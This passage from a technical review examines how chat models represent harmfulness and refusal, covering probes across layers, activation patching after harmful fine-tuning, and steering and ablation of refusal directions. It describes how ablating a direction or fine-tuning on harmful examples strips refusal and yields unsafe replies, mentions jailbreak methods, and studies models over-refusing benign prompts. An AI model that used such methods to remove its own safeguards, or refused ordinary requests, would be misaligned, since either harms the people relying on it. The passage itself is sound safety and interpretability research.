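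Many studies use prompts that don't separate harmfulness from refusal. The experiments in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used 100 harmful instructions, all of which the model refused, and 100 Alpaca instructions. The model also refused the harmful test prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* calls the direction from this kind of contrast a refusal direction. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed two directions from the same 300 AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts. They called the one from the end of the request "harmfulness" and the one from the template "refusal". Such names are based on assumptions about what each position encodes.

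Reblitz-Richardson's results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, show how the confound affects a comparison of directions. At the last token of the request, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977. The two contrasts shared many prompts, and Reblitz-Richardson calls it close to tautological to conclude from this similarity that refusal depends almost entirely on harm.

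Fine-tuning can make this problem worse by changing how often the model refuses. Li and colleagues reported unsafe answer rates of 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 61.2% for UltraMedical. If all the remaining replies were refusals, and neither model refused low-risk prompts, the difference in means would be about $h + 0.98f$ for the first model and $h + 0.39f$ for the second. The difference in means could therefore change substantially even if $h$ and $f$ were the same in both models.

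### Four groups instead of two

To separate risk from refusal, the researcher needs prompts in all four combinations. In the running example they might look like this:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk** | "Which drug would kill my uncle and leave no trace in an autopsy?" | The same question, reworded as a forensic query |
| **Low-risk** | "For my pharmacology exam: what is the lethal dose of morphine?" | "How should I store an opened bottle of cough syrup?" |

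With $\mu_{HR}$ for the average of the high-risk refused prompts, $\mu_{LA}$ for the low-risk answered ones, and so on, the two effects are

$$\hat h = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{HR}-\mu_{LR}) + (\mu_{HA}-\mu_{LA})\right], \qquad \hat f = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{HR}-\mu_{HA}) + (\mu_{LR}-\mu_{LA})\right]$$

Each bracket changes one property and holds the other fixed. If its two halves disagree, risk and refusal interact.

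Finding enough prompts for the two unusual groups is difficult. At Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of unsafe answers, collecting 50 high-risk prompts that the model answers would take more than 3,000 dangerous queries.

The model's errors also determine which prompts fall into these groups. Harmful requests that the model answers may be ambiguous, or it may not have recognised them as harmful. Harmless requests that it refuses often contain alarming words. Both effects shrink the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so comparing prompts with the same reply will probably understate how strongly the activations reflect risk in ordinary prompts.

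The replies must also be labelled reliably. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that detecting refusals by matching phrases such as "I am sorry" was less reliable for reasoning models. When replies are sampled at random, a single reply per prompt is a noisy label. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 replies for each prompt and recorded how many were not refusals. The prompt activations are the same for all 20 replies, so it is better to compare them with the refusal rate than with any single reply.

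### Where the unusual prompts fall

Zhao and colleagues used this four-group design in July 2025 on three chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen2 with seven billion parameters each and Llama 3 with eight billion. They began by leaving out the template tokens after the request, which made the models refuse fewer harmful AdvBench requests:

| Model | Refused with template tokens | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
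| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The drop suggests that part of the decision to refuse happens at the template tokens. But chat training had always included those tokens, so the drop might instead come from the unfamiliar format. The models still refused most requests, so refusal can't depend on the template alone.

The researchers then averaged the activations of refused harmful and answered harmless prompts, the two usual groups, and scored the unusual prompts by which average they resembled more:

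$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{HR}) - \cos(x, \mu_{LA})$$

A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the refused harmful ones. The average scores changed sign between the two positions:

| Token | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Last token of the template | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

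Prompts grouped mainly by whether they were harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model refused them at the end of the template. In Llama 2, grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested nearby tokens, averaging over the middle layers. The last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of unusual prompt grouped by harm in all three models.

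Both kinds of information could still be present at both positions. In the model with shifts $h$ and $f$, and with distances instead of cosines for simplicity, an answered harmful prompt lies at $c + h$. Its distance from the refused harmful average, $c + h + f$, is the length of $f$, and its distance from the answered harmless average, $c$, is the length of $h$, so it is closer to the refused harmful average whenever $h$ is longer. A refused harmless prompt, at $c + f$, is closer to that average whenever $f$ is longer. The test shows only which effect is larger at each token, and the difference may be small.

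The evidence that activations at the template token reflect refusal is fairly strong. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, as did some of the harmless prompts the model answered. The refused ones still resembled refused harmful requests from other collections, so a shared source can't explain the result. Goel and colleagues also found that a direction derived from harmful and harmless requests predicted refusals of people in distress, which fits the same interpretation.

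There are two rival explanations for the result at the end of the request. First, the answered harmful requests may have resembled the refused ones more closely there than at the template position simply because more of them came from the same collections. For the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues could use harmful requests that the model answered when the template was missing, including many from AdvBench, a main source of the refused group. For the template position, the models refused nearly everything in AdvBench, so they also drew on SORRY-Bench, a collection with 44 categories of harm.

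The second explanation is that the harmful prompts and the XSTest questions may end in different kinds of token. The published XSTest examples end in question marks, while Chang and colleagues' harmful requests, many of them also from AdvBench, mostly end in words. If punctuation dominated the activation at this position, refused XSTest questions would look harmless regardless of how the model processed their content. Zhao and colleagues don't mention balancing the endings when they describe their data.

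Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm score at the end of the request, averaged over layers, and tested it on SORRY-Bench requests that each model had answered. It classified 93.9% of them as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The researchers acknowledge that the usual threshold of zero may be badly placed, but in Llama 3 and Qwen2 the pattern in averages across prompts was a poor guide to individual prompts.

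The harm and refusal scores also usually rise and fall together. On Llama 2, they correlated fairly strongly across the harmful prompts it refused and the harmless prompts it answered, so the case for separating them depends on prompts where they diverge.

### Reversing the meaning of "No"

Zhao and colleagues next computed two directions from differences in mean activations, one between harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the request, and the other between refused and answered prompts at the end of the template. On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1 (an angle of 84°). This is weak evidence that they represent different concepts, since one concept could have different directions at different tokens. For example, in Chua and colleagues' study of Qwen2.5-7B, two directions both labelled "harmfulness", one from the request and one from the reply, had a cosine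 of only 0.19 at layer 12.

The researchers also tested steering by adding each direction to the activations of harmless requests and counting refusals. On Llama 3, the harm direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. These rates don't show whether the model now treated the requests as harmful or the vector had simply triggered the words of a refusal.

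Their solution was to change the question. The prompt described what the user wanted, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The two interpretations now predict opposite answers for a harmless request:

| What the added direction increases | Ordinary request | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement that the request is harmful | Refusal | "Certainly" |
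| Tendency to refuse | Refusal | "No" |

On Qwen2, adding the harm direction changed answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harm direction from harmful requests produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Other wordings of the question and the other models gave similar results.

The model already answered "No" to harmless requests, so a direction that promotes "No" could have little visible effect. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests was more informative, because it tended to produce "Certainly". Reducing the tendency to refuse shouldn't make a harmless request more harmful, so this result suggests that the direction affects the form of the answer more than the judgement behind it.

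Some of the contrast between the harm and refusal directions may come from where Zhao and colleagues added the vectors. They added the harm direction only to tokens before the reversed question, but added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added only to the request. They also had to adjust the question for different models, since these small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

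Another experiment on Qwen2 is evidence that the effect depends on which harm direction is used. The researchers took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence and subtracted harm directions fitted to different categories. At the best layer, the direction from the same category produced "No" in 100% of cases, the one from political campaigning in 32%, and the average over all categories in 52%. Steering with an arbitrary vector would probably not give this pattern. In the running example, a harm direction fitted to general requests may therefore work poorly on medical ones.

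### Newer models

Later studies support a distinction between the two positions, but the evidence that the harm direction encodes a judgement of harm has held up less well. On GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a d′ of 5.01 between harmful and harmless prompts, and a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction and the refusal direction read at a later token. On the reversed question, steering along the harm direction changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with a random direction of matching length as a control, the harm direction changed no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The result on Llama 3.1, the model family of the running example, is therefore unreliable.

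Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to five families of chat models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 but well apart at layer 27. To compare families, they chose layers using a score that is higher when the cosine between the two directions is lower, so some separation was likely from the start. The separation on the prompt still varied between families. Their account of Qwen2.5-7B is inconsistent. In one analysis they report cosines of only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network, but in another they describe it as one of the more entangled models.

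They also examined successful jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised so that the model answers a harmful request. Jailbreaks provide examples for the "harmful but answered" group without relying on ordinary errors, though the disguise changes the wording. On Llama 3.1 at layer 27, a jailbreak that assigns the model a persona left the harm score high and the refusal score low, as Zhao and colleagues' account would predict. With a second method, which rewrites the request until it works, the model answered even though the refusal score was high and the harm score was negative, so a high score along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

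*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) may point to another exception. Its refusal direction separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones at layer 11, but refused harmless prompts overlapped with the answered ones. The overlap contradicts Zhao and colleagues' result if the direction came from a template token, as in the method by Arditi and colleagues that the study replicated, but agrees with it if the direction came from the end of the request.

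Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the end of the template matters for behaviour. They compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and tested whether the model with the higher refusal score on a jailbreak prompt also refused it more often. At the last template token, in a late layer, the difference in refusal score had a correlation of 0.58 with the difference in how often the models refused. The correlation was never above 0.23 at the five earliest template tokens, and was at most 0.14 when they used the harm direction at the end of the request. Most of the link with refusal appeared at the template's last two tokens, so "the template" is too vague a description of where to read.

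With reasoning models, even the last template token may be too early, because the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an argument that the request was harmful, the model refused all seven benign requests. The opposite argument made it comply with six of ten requests that it normally refused. The samples are tiny, but activations recorded before the reasoning can't reflect a decision that the reasoning later changes. Chua and colleagues read later tokens, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. That average also reflects the reply's wording, so it would differ between a refusal and an answer even if the model treated the two requests alike.

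In the running example, the researcher should record activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template for all 200 prompts, and fit a separate direction at each. If "high-risk" means high-stakes advice, the researcher can also avoid the refusal confound by keeping only prompts that both models answer, since the starting model probably answers most questions about children's medicine doses. If it means dangerous requests, this filter would leave almost no high-risk prompts, so the four groups are the better option, even if two of them are small.

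## Which layers carry the difference

Both of these tokens have a separate activation at every layer. To compare layers, researchers usually fit a direction at each one, score held-out prompts along it, and plot d′ or AUROC against depth. The resulting layer curve shows where a probe can tell the two classes apart, which is not necessarily where the model identifies a request as dangerous.

### Reading a layer curve

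The start of the curve depends mostly on which token the activations are taken from. The last token of the template is the same in every prompt, so the AUROC there is exactly 0.5 before the first layer. At the last token of the request, the curve can start high if the two classes end in different words. It can also start high if the researcher averages activations over all tokens, because the average reflects the vocabulary of the whole prompt.

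A rise in the curve can mean that the layers have computed something new about the request, or that attention has copied the information from an earlier token, where a probe could have read it several layers before. Plotting the curve for several tokens helps show which happened.

Once the classes separate, the curve often stays high because earlier contributions remain in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels them. A plateau from layer 10 to 32 is therefore not evidence that all those layers process risk. Subtracting the previous layer's activation from a layer's own isolates what that layer added. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) lists such differences among the features a probe could use.

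A fall in d′ or AUROC does not necessarily mean that the model has discarded information. Suppose that after layer 5 the class averages are 2 apart along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The d′ is then 4 and the AUROC 0.998. If later layers preserve this gap but add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 2, d′ along the same direction drops to 0.97 and the AUROC to 0.75. Whether a fall appears can also depend on the measure. In Llorente-Saguer's study, the AUROC of projections collapsed in the middle layers of the Qwen2.5 models, while a measure based on angles stayed above 0.95 throughout.

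Raw distances between the class averages are not comparable across layers, because activation vectors usually get longer as layers add to them. If the averages are 0.5 apart at layer 5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 10 apart at layer 30 with a standard deviation of 10, the distance grows twentyfold while d′ falls from 2 to 1. Multiplying every activation at a layer by the same positive number changes neither d′ nor AUROC along a given direction.

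The size of the activations can, however, change which direction a trained probe finds. If activations are ten times as large, the same scores need weights a tenth as large, so a penalty on squared weights becomes a hundred times weaker. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) rescaled its activations because the penalty's effect otherwise varied erratically from layer to layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) did not normalise activations, and its probes for self-harm content worked best at 93% to 97% of the depth in all four models. If those probes used a fixed penalty, the late peak could partly reflect the size of the activations.

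### Why the peak moves

The shape of the curve also depends on the prompts. Balani and Panda drew curves for two contrasts on the same models, reading the last token of the prompt:

| Model | Layers | Best layer, AdvBench against Alpaca | Best layer, within XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 13 | 23 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 32 | 3 | 20 |

They suggest that a real semantic distinction takes more computation than a surface cue. That is plausible, but the English AUROC at these peaks was 0.997 to 1.000. When many layers score almost perfectly, tiny differences decide which one has the highest score, so layer 3 may have been the earliest of several layers with nearly equal scores. The paper also describes both XSTest classes as safe prompts at one point. This is probably a mistake, since the benchmark's 200 contrast prompts are unsafe.

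When Balani and Panda applied the Qwen probes to Swahili translations, the AUROC was still 0.991 for AdvBench against Alpaca but only 0.786 for XSTest. Differences between layers would be easier to see in a plot of AUROC by layer for the harder XSTest task, where scores are not already close to the maximum of 1.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder found an AUROC of about 0.9 in both the early and final layers, and concluded that a probe can detect harm-related information early in the model's computation. But their harmful prompts came mainly from a published red-teaming collection and their harmless ones from ordinary datasets such as Alpaca, so differences in wording and source could account for much of the early result. Information that enters the residual stream early can also persist to the final layer.

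*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) includes a useful control. Besides testing its probes on harmful and benign prompts, it tested whether they separated two collections that were both harmless:

| Probe | Harmful against benign, AUROC | Two harmless collections, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.643 | 0.866 |
| Layer 16 | 0.933 | 0.792 |

The layer 8 probe was better at telling collections apart than at detecting harm. The layer 16 probe was much better at detecting harm, but it still separated the harmless collections well above chance. In the running example, the researcher could draw the same control curve by using each layer's risk probe to score low-risk medical questions from two sources.

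Probing a deeper layer doesn't make up for badly matched training data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, probes on the first, middle and last layers all degraded to a similar extent on new datasets. A probe at any layer can rely on vocabulary or phrasing if these separate the training classes throughout the model.

### Choosing a layer

Reporting the best of 32 layers inflates the score for the reason given earlier, so the researcher has to confirm it on a separate set of prompts or instead choose the layer by a rule before seeing any test data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) chose the layer by such a rule for probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in a software tool's output. In applications the probes had not seen, the chosen layer was the best one for three of six models. Its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's for two others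 and 0.08 below for the last. These gaps slightly overstate how much the rule lowered AUROC, because the best layer was picked on the test data.

Because the best layer varied between models, Goel, Maji and Mazumder combined the scores from all layers, using their average, their maximum or a weighted average. This makes a monitor less dependent on the choice of one layer, but it includes early layers, where vocabulary may dominate, and the combined score doesn't show which layers carry the difference. David and Fomin read activations at about two thirds of the depth and checked two layers per model, which is an easy way to see whether a conclusion depends on the exact layer.

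The location of the peak is usually less certain than its height. Llorente-Saguer used validation prompts to select layer 5 in a Llama 3.2 model and layer 22 in a Qwen2.5 model, and the optimised direction had an AUROC of 0.988 in both. The curves for the Llama 3.2 family were above 0.92 from the early layers onwards, so a slightly different set of prompts could easily have led to the choice of another layer.

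With only 200 prompts, the researcher in the running example can choose the layer separately within each training fold, using no prompts from the test fold. If the layers chosen in five folds are 9, 14, 15, 22 and 27, the data don't support a claim about one particular layer. To compare the fine-tuned model with its starting model, the researcher should use the same layer in both, because using different layers could itself create a difference between them.

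### "Safety layers"

Li, Yao and colleagues went further in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024; presented at ICLR 2025). They argued that a small block of consecutive middle layers is crucial for recognising malicious requests, and that safety training creates this block.

They studied four chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and read the last token of a fixed template. They repeatedly drew a normal question $n$ with a second normal question $n'$, and a normal question with a malicious one $m$. At each layer they averaged the difference between the angles:

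$$\angle(n, m) - \angle(n, n')$$

In the first few layers, malicious questions were no further from normal questions than normal questions were from each other. In the middle layers, a gap appeared, grew quickly and then levelled off. The pretrained versions of three of the models showed no noticeable gap at any layer. Li, Yao and colleagues took this as a sign that those models couldn't distinguish malicious questions from normal ones.

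To find the boundaries of the block, they multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counted refusals on 721 harmless questions containing dangerous-sounding verbs. In Phi-3-mini, multiplying the weights in layers 11 to 15 by 0.8 reduced refusals from 270 to 149. Ending the range at layer 14 gave 190 refusals, and ending it at layer 16 gave 181. The lower boundary was less clear-cut, since starting at layer 10 gave 177 refusals but starting at layer 9 gave 163. The published ranges were layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, which each have 32 layers, and 6 to 11 in Gemma-2b-it, which has 18.

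These results are better evidence about refusal than about recognising malice, because the last template token reflects the coming reply, the scaling test measures refusals, and pretrained models have no safety training that would make them refuse. The study also used one generic template for all four models instead of their own chat templates, which could have affected how they refused.

Pretrained models may still encode whether a question is malicious, even though they show no gap between the curves. Suppose every activation contains the same vector of length 10 plus noise of total length 5, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Malicious questions add a shift of length 1, perpendicular to the common vector. The average angle is then about 36.9° between two normal questions and 37.2° between a normal and a malicious one. The curves would nearly overlap on a graph, but the noise along the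 shift has a standard deviation of only 5/64, or about 0.08, so the two kinds of question are almost 13 standard deviations apart in that direction (d′ ≈ 13).

The probes in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* separated harmful from benign prompts almost as well in pretrained models as in chat models. On prompts from a single collection, their AUROC across four depths ranged from 0.915 to 0.944 in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.958 to 0.972 in its chat version.

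### Patching the starting model into the fine-tuned one

In the same paper, Jungseob Lee and colleagues used activation patching to find the depth from which a model that has stopped refusing can be made to refuse again. They used LoRA to fine-tune six open-weight chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92% to 96% of AdvBench requests before fine-tuning and none after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

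The starting model and the fine-tuned model then process identical tokens. At one chosen layer, the researchers replace the fine-tuned model's activations for the entire prompt with the starting model's. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers use these activations to produce the next token. Both models receive that token, the researchers replace the fine-tuned model's activation for it at the same layer, and the process repeats until the reply ends.

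If $S$ is a layer of the starting model and $F$ a layer of the fine-tuned one, numbered from 0 to 31, patching after layer $\ell$ amounts to running

$$F_{31} \circ \dots \circ F_{\ell+1} \circ S_{\ell} \circ \dots \circ S_0$$

on the tokens, from right to left. The reply therefore comes from a hybrid with the starting model's lower layers and the fine-tuned model's upper layers. A researcher who has kept the LoRA correction separate should get the same result by switching it off in layers 0 to $\ell$.

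Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its opening contained a standard refusal phrase and the text was fluent. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on 100 harmful examples, refusal returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Patching produced a refusal rate of at most 1% at layer 9, at most 5% at layer 12, and 77% to 91% at layer 15, depending on the training run. From layer 18 onward, the rate was close to that of the starting model.

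The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer at which patching produces at least half the refusal rate it produces at the last layer. After 100 examples, the average transition depth ranged from 47% of the model's depth in Tulu 3 to 81% in Yi 1.5, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 53%. The main sweep tested only eight layers per model, three to five layers apart, so these positions are approximate.

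The depth of the transition also depends on the fine-tuning. In the Llama model, the transition came on average 38% of the way through the layers after fine-tuning on five harmful examples. In all six models, it was deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest number that had removed refusal. The depth therefore depends on the particular pair of starting and fine-tuned models, not just the starting model.

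### Checking that the patched state matters

Replacing thousands of numbers in the middle of a run might disturb the model enough to make it refuse for no good reason. As a check, Lee and colleagues patched the fine-tuned model's own state back into it, which changed nothing. This rules out an effect of the procedure itself, but a state from another prompt might still produce a generic refusal. They therefore also took the starting model's state from a different harmful prompt or from a harmless one. The refusal rates for the Llama model, over three training runs, were as follows:

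| Source of the starting model's state | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 0% | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful prompt | 0% | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| Harmless prompt | 0–3% | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

The harmless states are the most informative control. They were just as unrelated to the request, but refusal never exceeded 10% with them, so disruption alone can't explain the recovery of refusal.

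The results for other harmful prompts are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues conclude that recovery depends both on the kind of prompt that supplies the state and on how well that prompt matches the request. But if the patch replaced every token's state, the upper layers would receive only the other harmful prompt's states, and the starting model would normally refuse that prompt too. Prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, which might explain some of the shortfall at layers 18 and 23.

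### Readable is not the same as recoverable

Putting the probe results for Llama-3.1-8B beside the patching results shows why the two methods can give different depths:

| Layer | AUROC, pretrained model | AUROC, starting model | Refusal after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.915 | 0.958 | 0–1% |
| 14 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 15–75% |
| 24 | 0.937 | 0.965 | 93–96% |

At layer 9 of the starting model, a probe can separate harmful from benign prompts. But when the activations from that layer are patched into the fine-tuned model, its later layers almost never produce a refusal. Those layers may no longer turn the information into a refusal, or the probe may be detecting something that refusal never depended on. Patching in the starting model's activations from layer 24 does produce refusals. The probe can therefore detect harmful prompts at an earlier layer than the one at which patching leads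 to refusal.

The state patched at layer 15 contains everything the starting model has computed up to that point, so recovery there doesn't prove that layer 15 itself determines whether the model refuses. Recovery shows that the changes above layer 15 aren't enough to prevent refusal when the state below is intact, but not that they are harmless. Changes outside the layers that patching identifies can also remove refusal.

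In the running example, patching is useful only if medical fine-tuning has removed much of the model's refusal. Lee and colleagues excluded runs in which the fine-tuned model still refused more than 20% of harmful requests, because those runs had less refusal to recover. A medical model that gives five unsafe answers to 100 dangerous questions would probably fail this test, while one like UltraMedical might pass. The researcher would have to count refusals directly, because an answer without a refusal isn't always unsafe. Of the study's 91,090 replies to harmful prompts, an automatic classifier rated 8,917 as safe even though they contained no refusal phrase.

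## Whether the model uses the difference

A probe can detect information that no later layer uses, so testing whether the model uses the difference requires changing the activations during a run. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and ablation removes their component along a direction.

### Why later layers may ignore a readable difference

Suppose activations have two dimensions, both equal to 0 for low-risk prompts and 1 for high-risk ones, and the later layers compute the tendency to refuse from the first dimension alone. A probe on the second dimension separates the classes perfectly, but changing that dimension never affects the reply.

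The difference in means, (1, 1), combines both dimensions. Removing it turns a high-risk activation of (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the model stops refusing. The researcher could conclude that refusal depends on something along this direction, but not that it depends on both dimensions.

In a real model, let $f$ be the log-odds that the reply is a refusal, and $g$ the gradient of $f$, which points in the direction that raises $f$ fastest. A small step of length $\alpha$ along a unit vector $\hat u$ changes $f$ by about

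$$\Delta f \approx \alpha\, g \cdot \hat u = \alpha \lVert g\rVert \cos(g, \hat u)$$

This formula doesn't include the separation between the classes, so a direction with a d′ of 5 has almost no effect if it is nearly perpendicular to $g$. A direction can also cause refusals even if the classes don't differ along it.

### The two interventions

For an activation $x$ and a unit vector $\hat r$, the formulas are

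$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha \hat r, \qquad x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

If $x$ is (3, 4) and $\hat r$ is (1, 0), steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4).

Steering and ablation are often applied to different parts of the model. Arditi and colleagues steered at one layer, adding the whole difference in means to the activation at every token. They ablated at every layer and every token, after both the attention block and the MLP, because a later layer could otherwise write the removed component back into the residual stream.

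Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, which may be an unusual value for any prompt. If harmless prompts average 5 and harmful ones average 9, zero is further from both averages than they are from each other. Refusals could then drop because the activation is unusual. Setting the component to 5 on harmful prompts would test more directly whether the model refuses them because they score higher.

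### Controls

Adding any long vector can disrupt a model, so the researcher should also steer with random vectors of the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $g$, so it should have little effect unless the disturbance itself changes the model's behavior. This control overturned one of Reblitz-Richardson's results on Llama 3.1, as described earlier.

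A random direction is a weaker control for ablation. An activation of length 10 typically has a component of 0.16 along a random direction. If its component along the difference in means is 3, the real ablation changes the activation about 19 times as much as the control does. This may partly explain why Goel and colleagues' random ablation left refusals almost unchanged. A stricter control would ablate the difference in means between two harmless sets of prompts, chosen so that the ablation removes a component of similar size.

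Steering the model on low-risk prompts as well tests whether the effect is specific to risk. If steering raises the refusal rate from 60% to 100% on high-risk prompts and from 0% to 100% on low-risk prompts, the direction controls refusal in general and doesn't help the model tell the two classes apart.

The replies also have to remain coherent, because counting refusal phrases would classify gibberish as compliance. A reply with no refusal phrase may also be harmless. When Arditi and colleagues ablated a direction in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the model explained that the Earth is round instead of refusing. They therefore scored refusal and harmful content separately.

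Finally, the researcher should test steps of several sizes, both along the direction and against it. If the direction controls the behaviour, a larger step should have a larger effect, at least until the rate reaches 0% or 100%, and a step the opposite way should reverse the effect. Small steps are easier to interpret because they keep the activations within their usual range. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted a quarter of a standard deviation along each harmful-minus-harmless direction, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the opening words of a compliant reply and of a refusal. A direction passed this test if its effect exceeded numerical error, which is evidence of some influence but not necessarily a large one.

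### Choosing a direction by its effects

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied both interventions to 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They chose a direction by its effect on the model rather than by how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts.

Each combination of a layer and a template token after the request gave one candidate, so Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 32 layers and five such tokens, had 160. The researchers tested each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that they had not used to compute it. To save time, they calculated the log-odds that the first token would be one that usually begins a refusal, such as "I" in the Llama 3 models, instead of generating full replies.

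They selected the candidate whose ablation lowered these log-odds most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to make a refusal more likely than not on harmless prompts. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. The candidate also had to come from the first 80% of the model's layers, because a direction near the output might only stop the model from writing the word "I".

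In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the selected direction came from layer 12 and the end-of-turn marker, the first template token after the request. Ablating it reduced the average log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts to −9.7, or odds of about 1 to 17,000. Adding it raised the average on harmless prompts to 7.7, or odds of about 2,200 to 1. Adding the direction had a far weaker effect in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where the average was only 0.13, barely above even odds.

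Picking the best of many candidates exaggerates its measured effect, but the main test used new prompts and full replies. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests without intervention. Ablation reduced refusals in all 13 models and led them to give unsafe replies. Adding the difference in means made the models refuse harmless Alpaca instructions, which they normally answered.

Ablation reduced refusal without much loss of general ability. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which models often refuse to discuss, so this drop may also come from the loss of refusal.

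These experiments are good evidence that the chosen directions influence refusal, but they are less informative about what the directions represent. When the chosen direction was added to its activations, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The model might have come to treat yoga as harmful, or it might have started to refuse and then given the usual reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent harm or danger, or might have no simple meaning. Zhao and colleagues later devised the question with reversed answers to try to separate these possibilities.

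### One direction or several

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues looked at a wider range of refusals in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026). They computed one direction for each of eleven kinds of prompt, each time using 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. Six kinds raised safety or policy concerns, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four others were requests that a model can't properly fulfil, for instance because they are incomplete or treat the model as a person with a body. The last kind came from XSTest.

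In Gemma-2-9b-it, cosines between the eleven directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions from repeated samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between kinds. Topic and wording might explain some of these differences, since a question about the model's childhood has little in common with a request for help with a crime.

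The researchers then steered Gemma along each direction and tested it on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. The ranges below cover all eleven directions:

| Steering strength α | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

At the highest strength, all the directions had nearly the same effect. But at a strength of 30, the refusal rate on benign prompts ranged from 38% along three of the directions to 82% along the one for professional advice. The effects converged at higher strengths partly because a refusal rate can't exceed 100%.

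The first row looks odd because steering *towards* refusal apparently lowered refusals of benign prompts from 50% to below 30%. The starting rate was 50% because the researchers had chosen prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each class. Comparing directions at a given strength is probably safer than comparing any of them with the unsteered model.

Similar steering effects don't prove that the directions share a mechanism. By the earlier formula, any direction with a positive cosine to $g$ increases refusal, and a larger $\alpha$ makes up for a smaller cosine. Two perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.7 with $g$, so they could raise refusal equally.

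The reasons for refusing also differed between directions. A language model classified the reasons that the steered models gave on 25 harmful prompts per direction. When Gemma was steered along the direction from requests that treat it as a person, all of its refusals cited its own limitations, whereas along the direction for professional advice, all of them cited safety or ethics. Refusal rates sometimes differed too. In Qwen-7B-Chat, steering along the direction from incomplete requests left refusals at 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of benign ones, about the same as without steering, while the other ten directions raised both rates to at least 90%.

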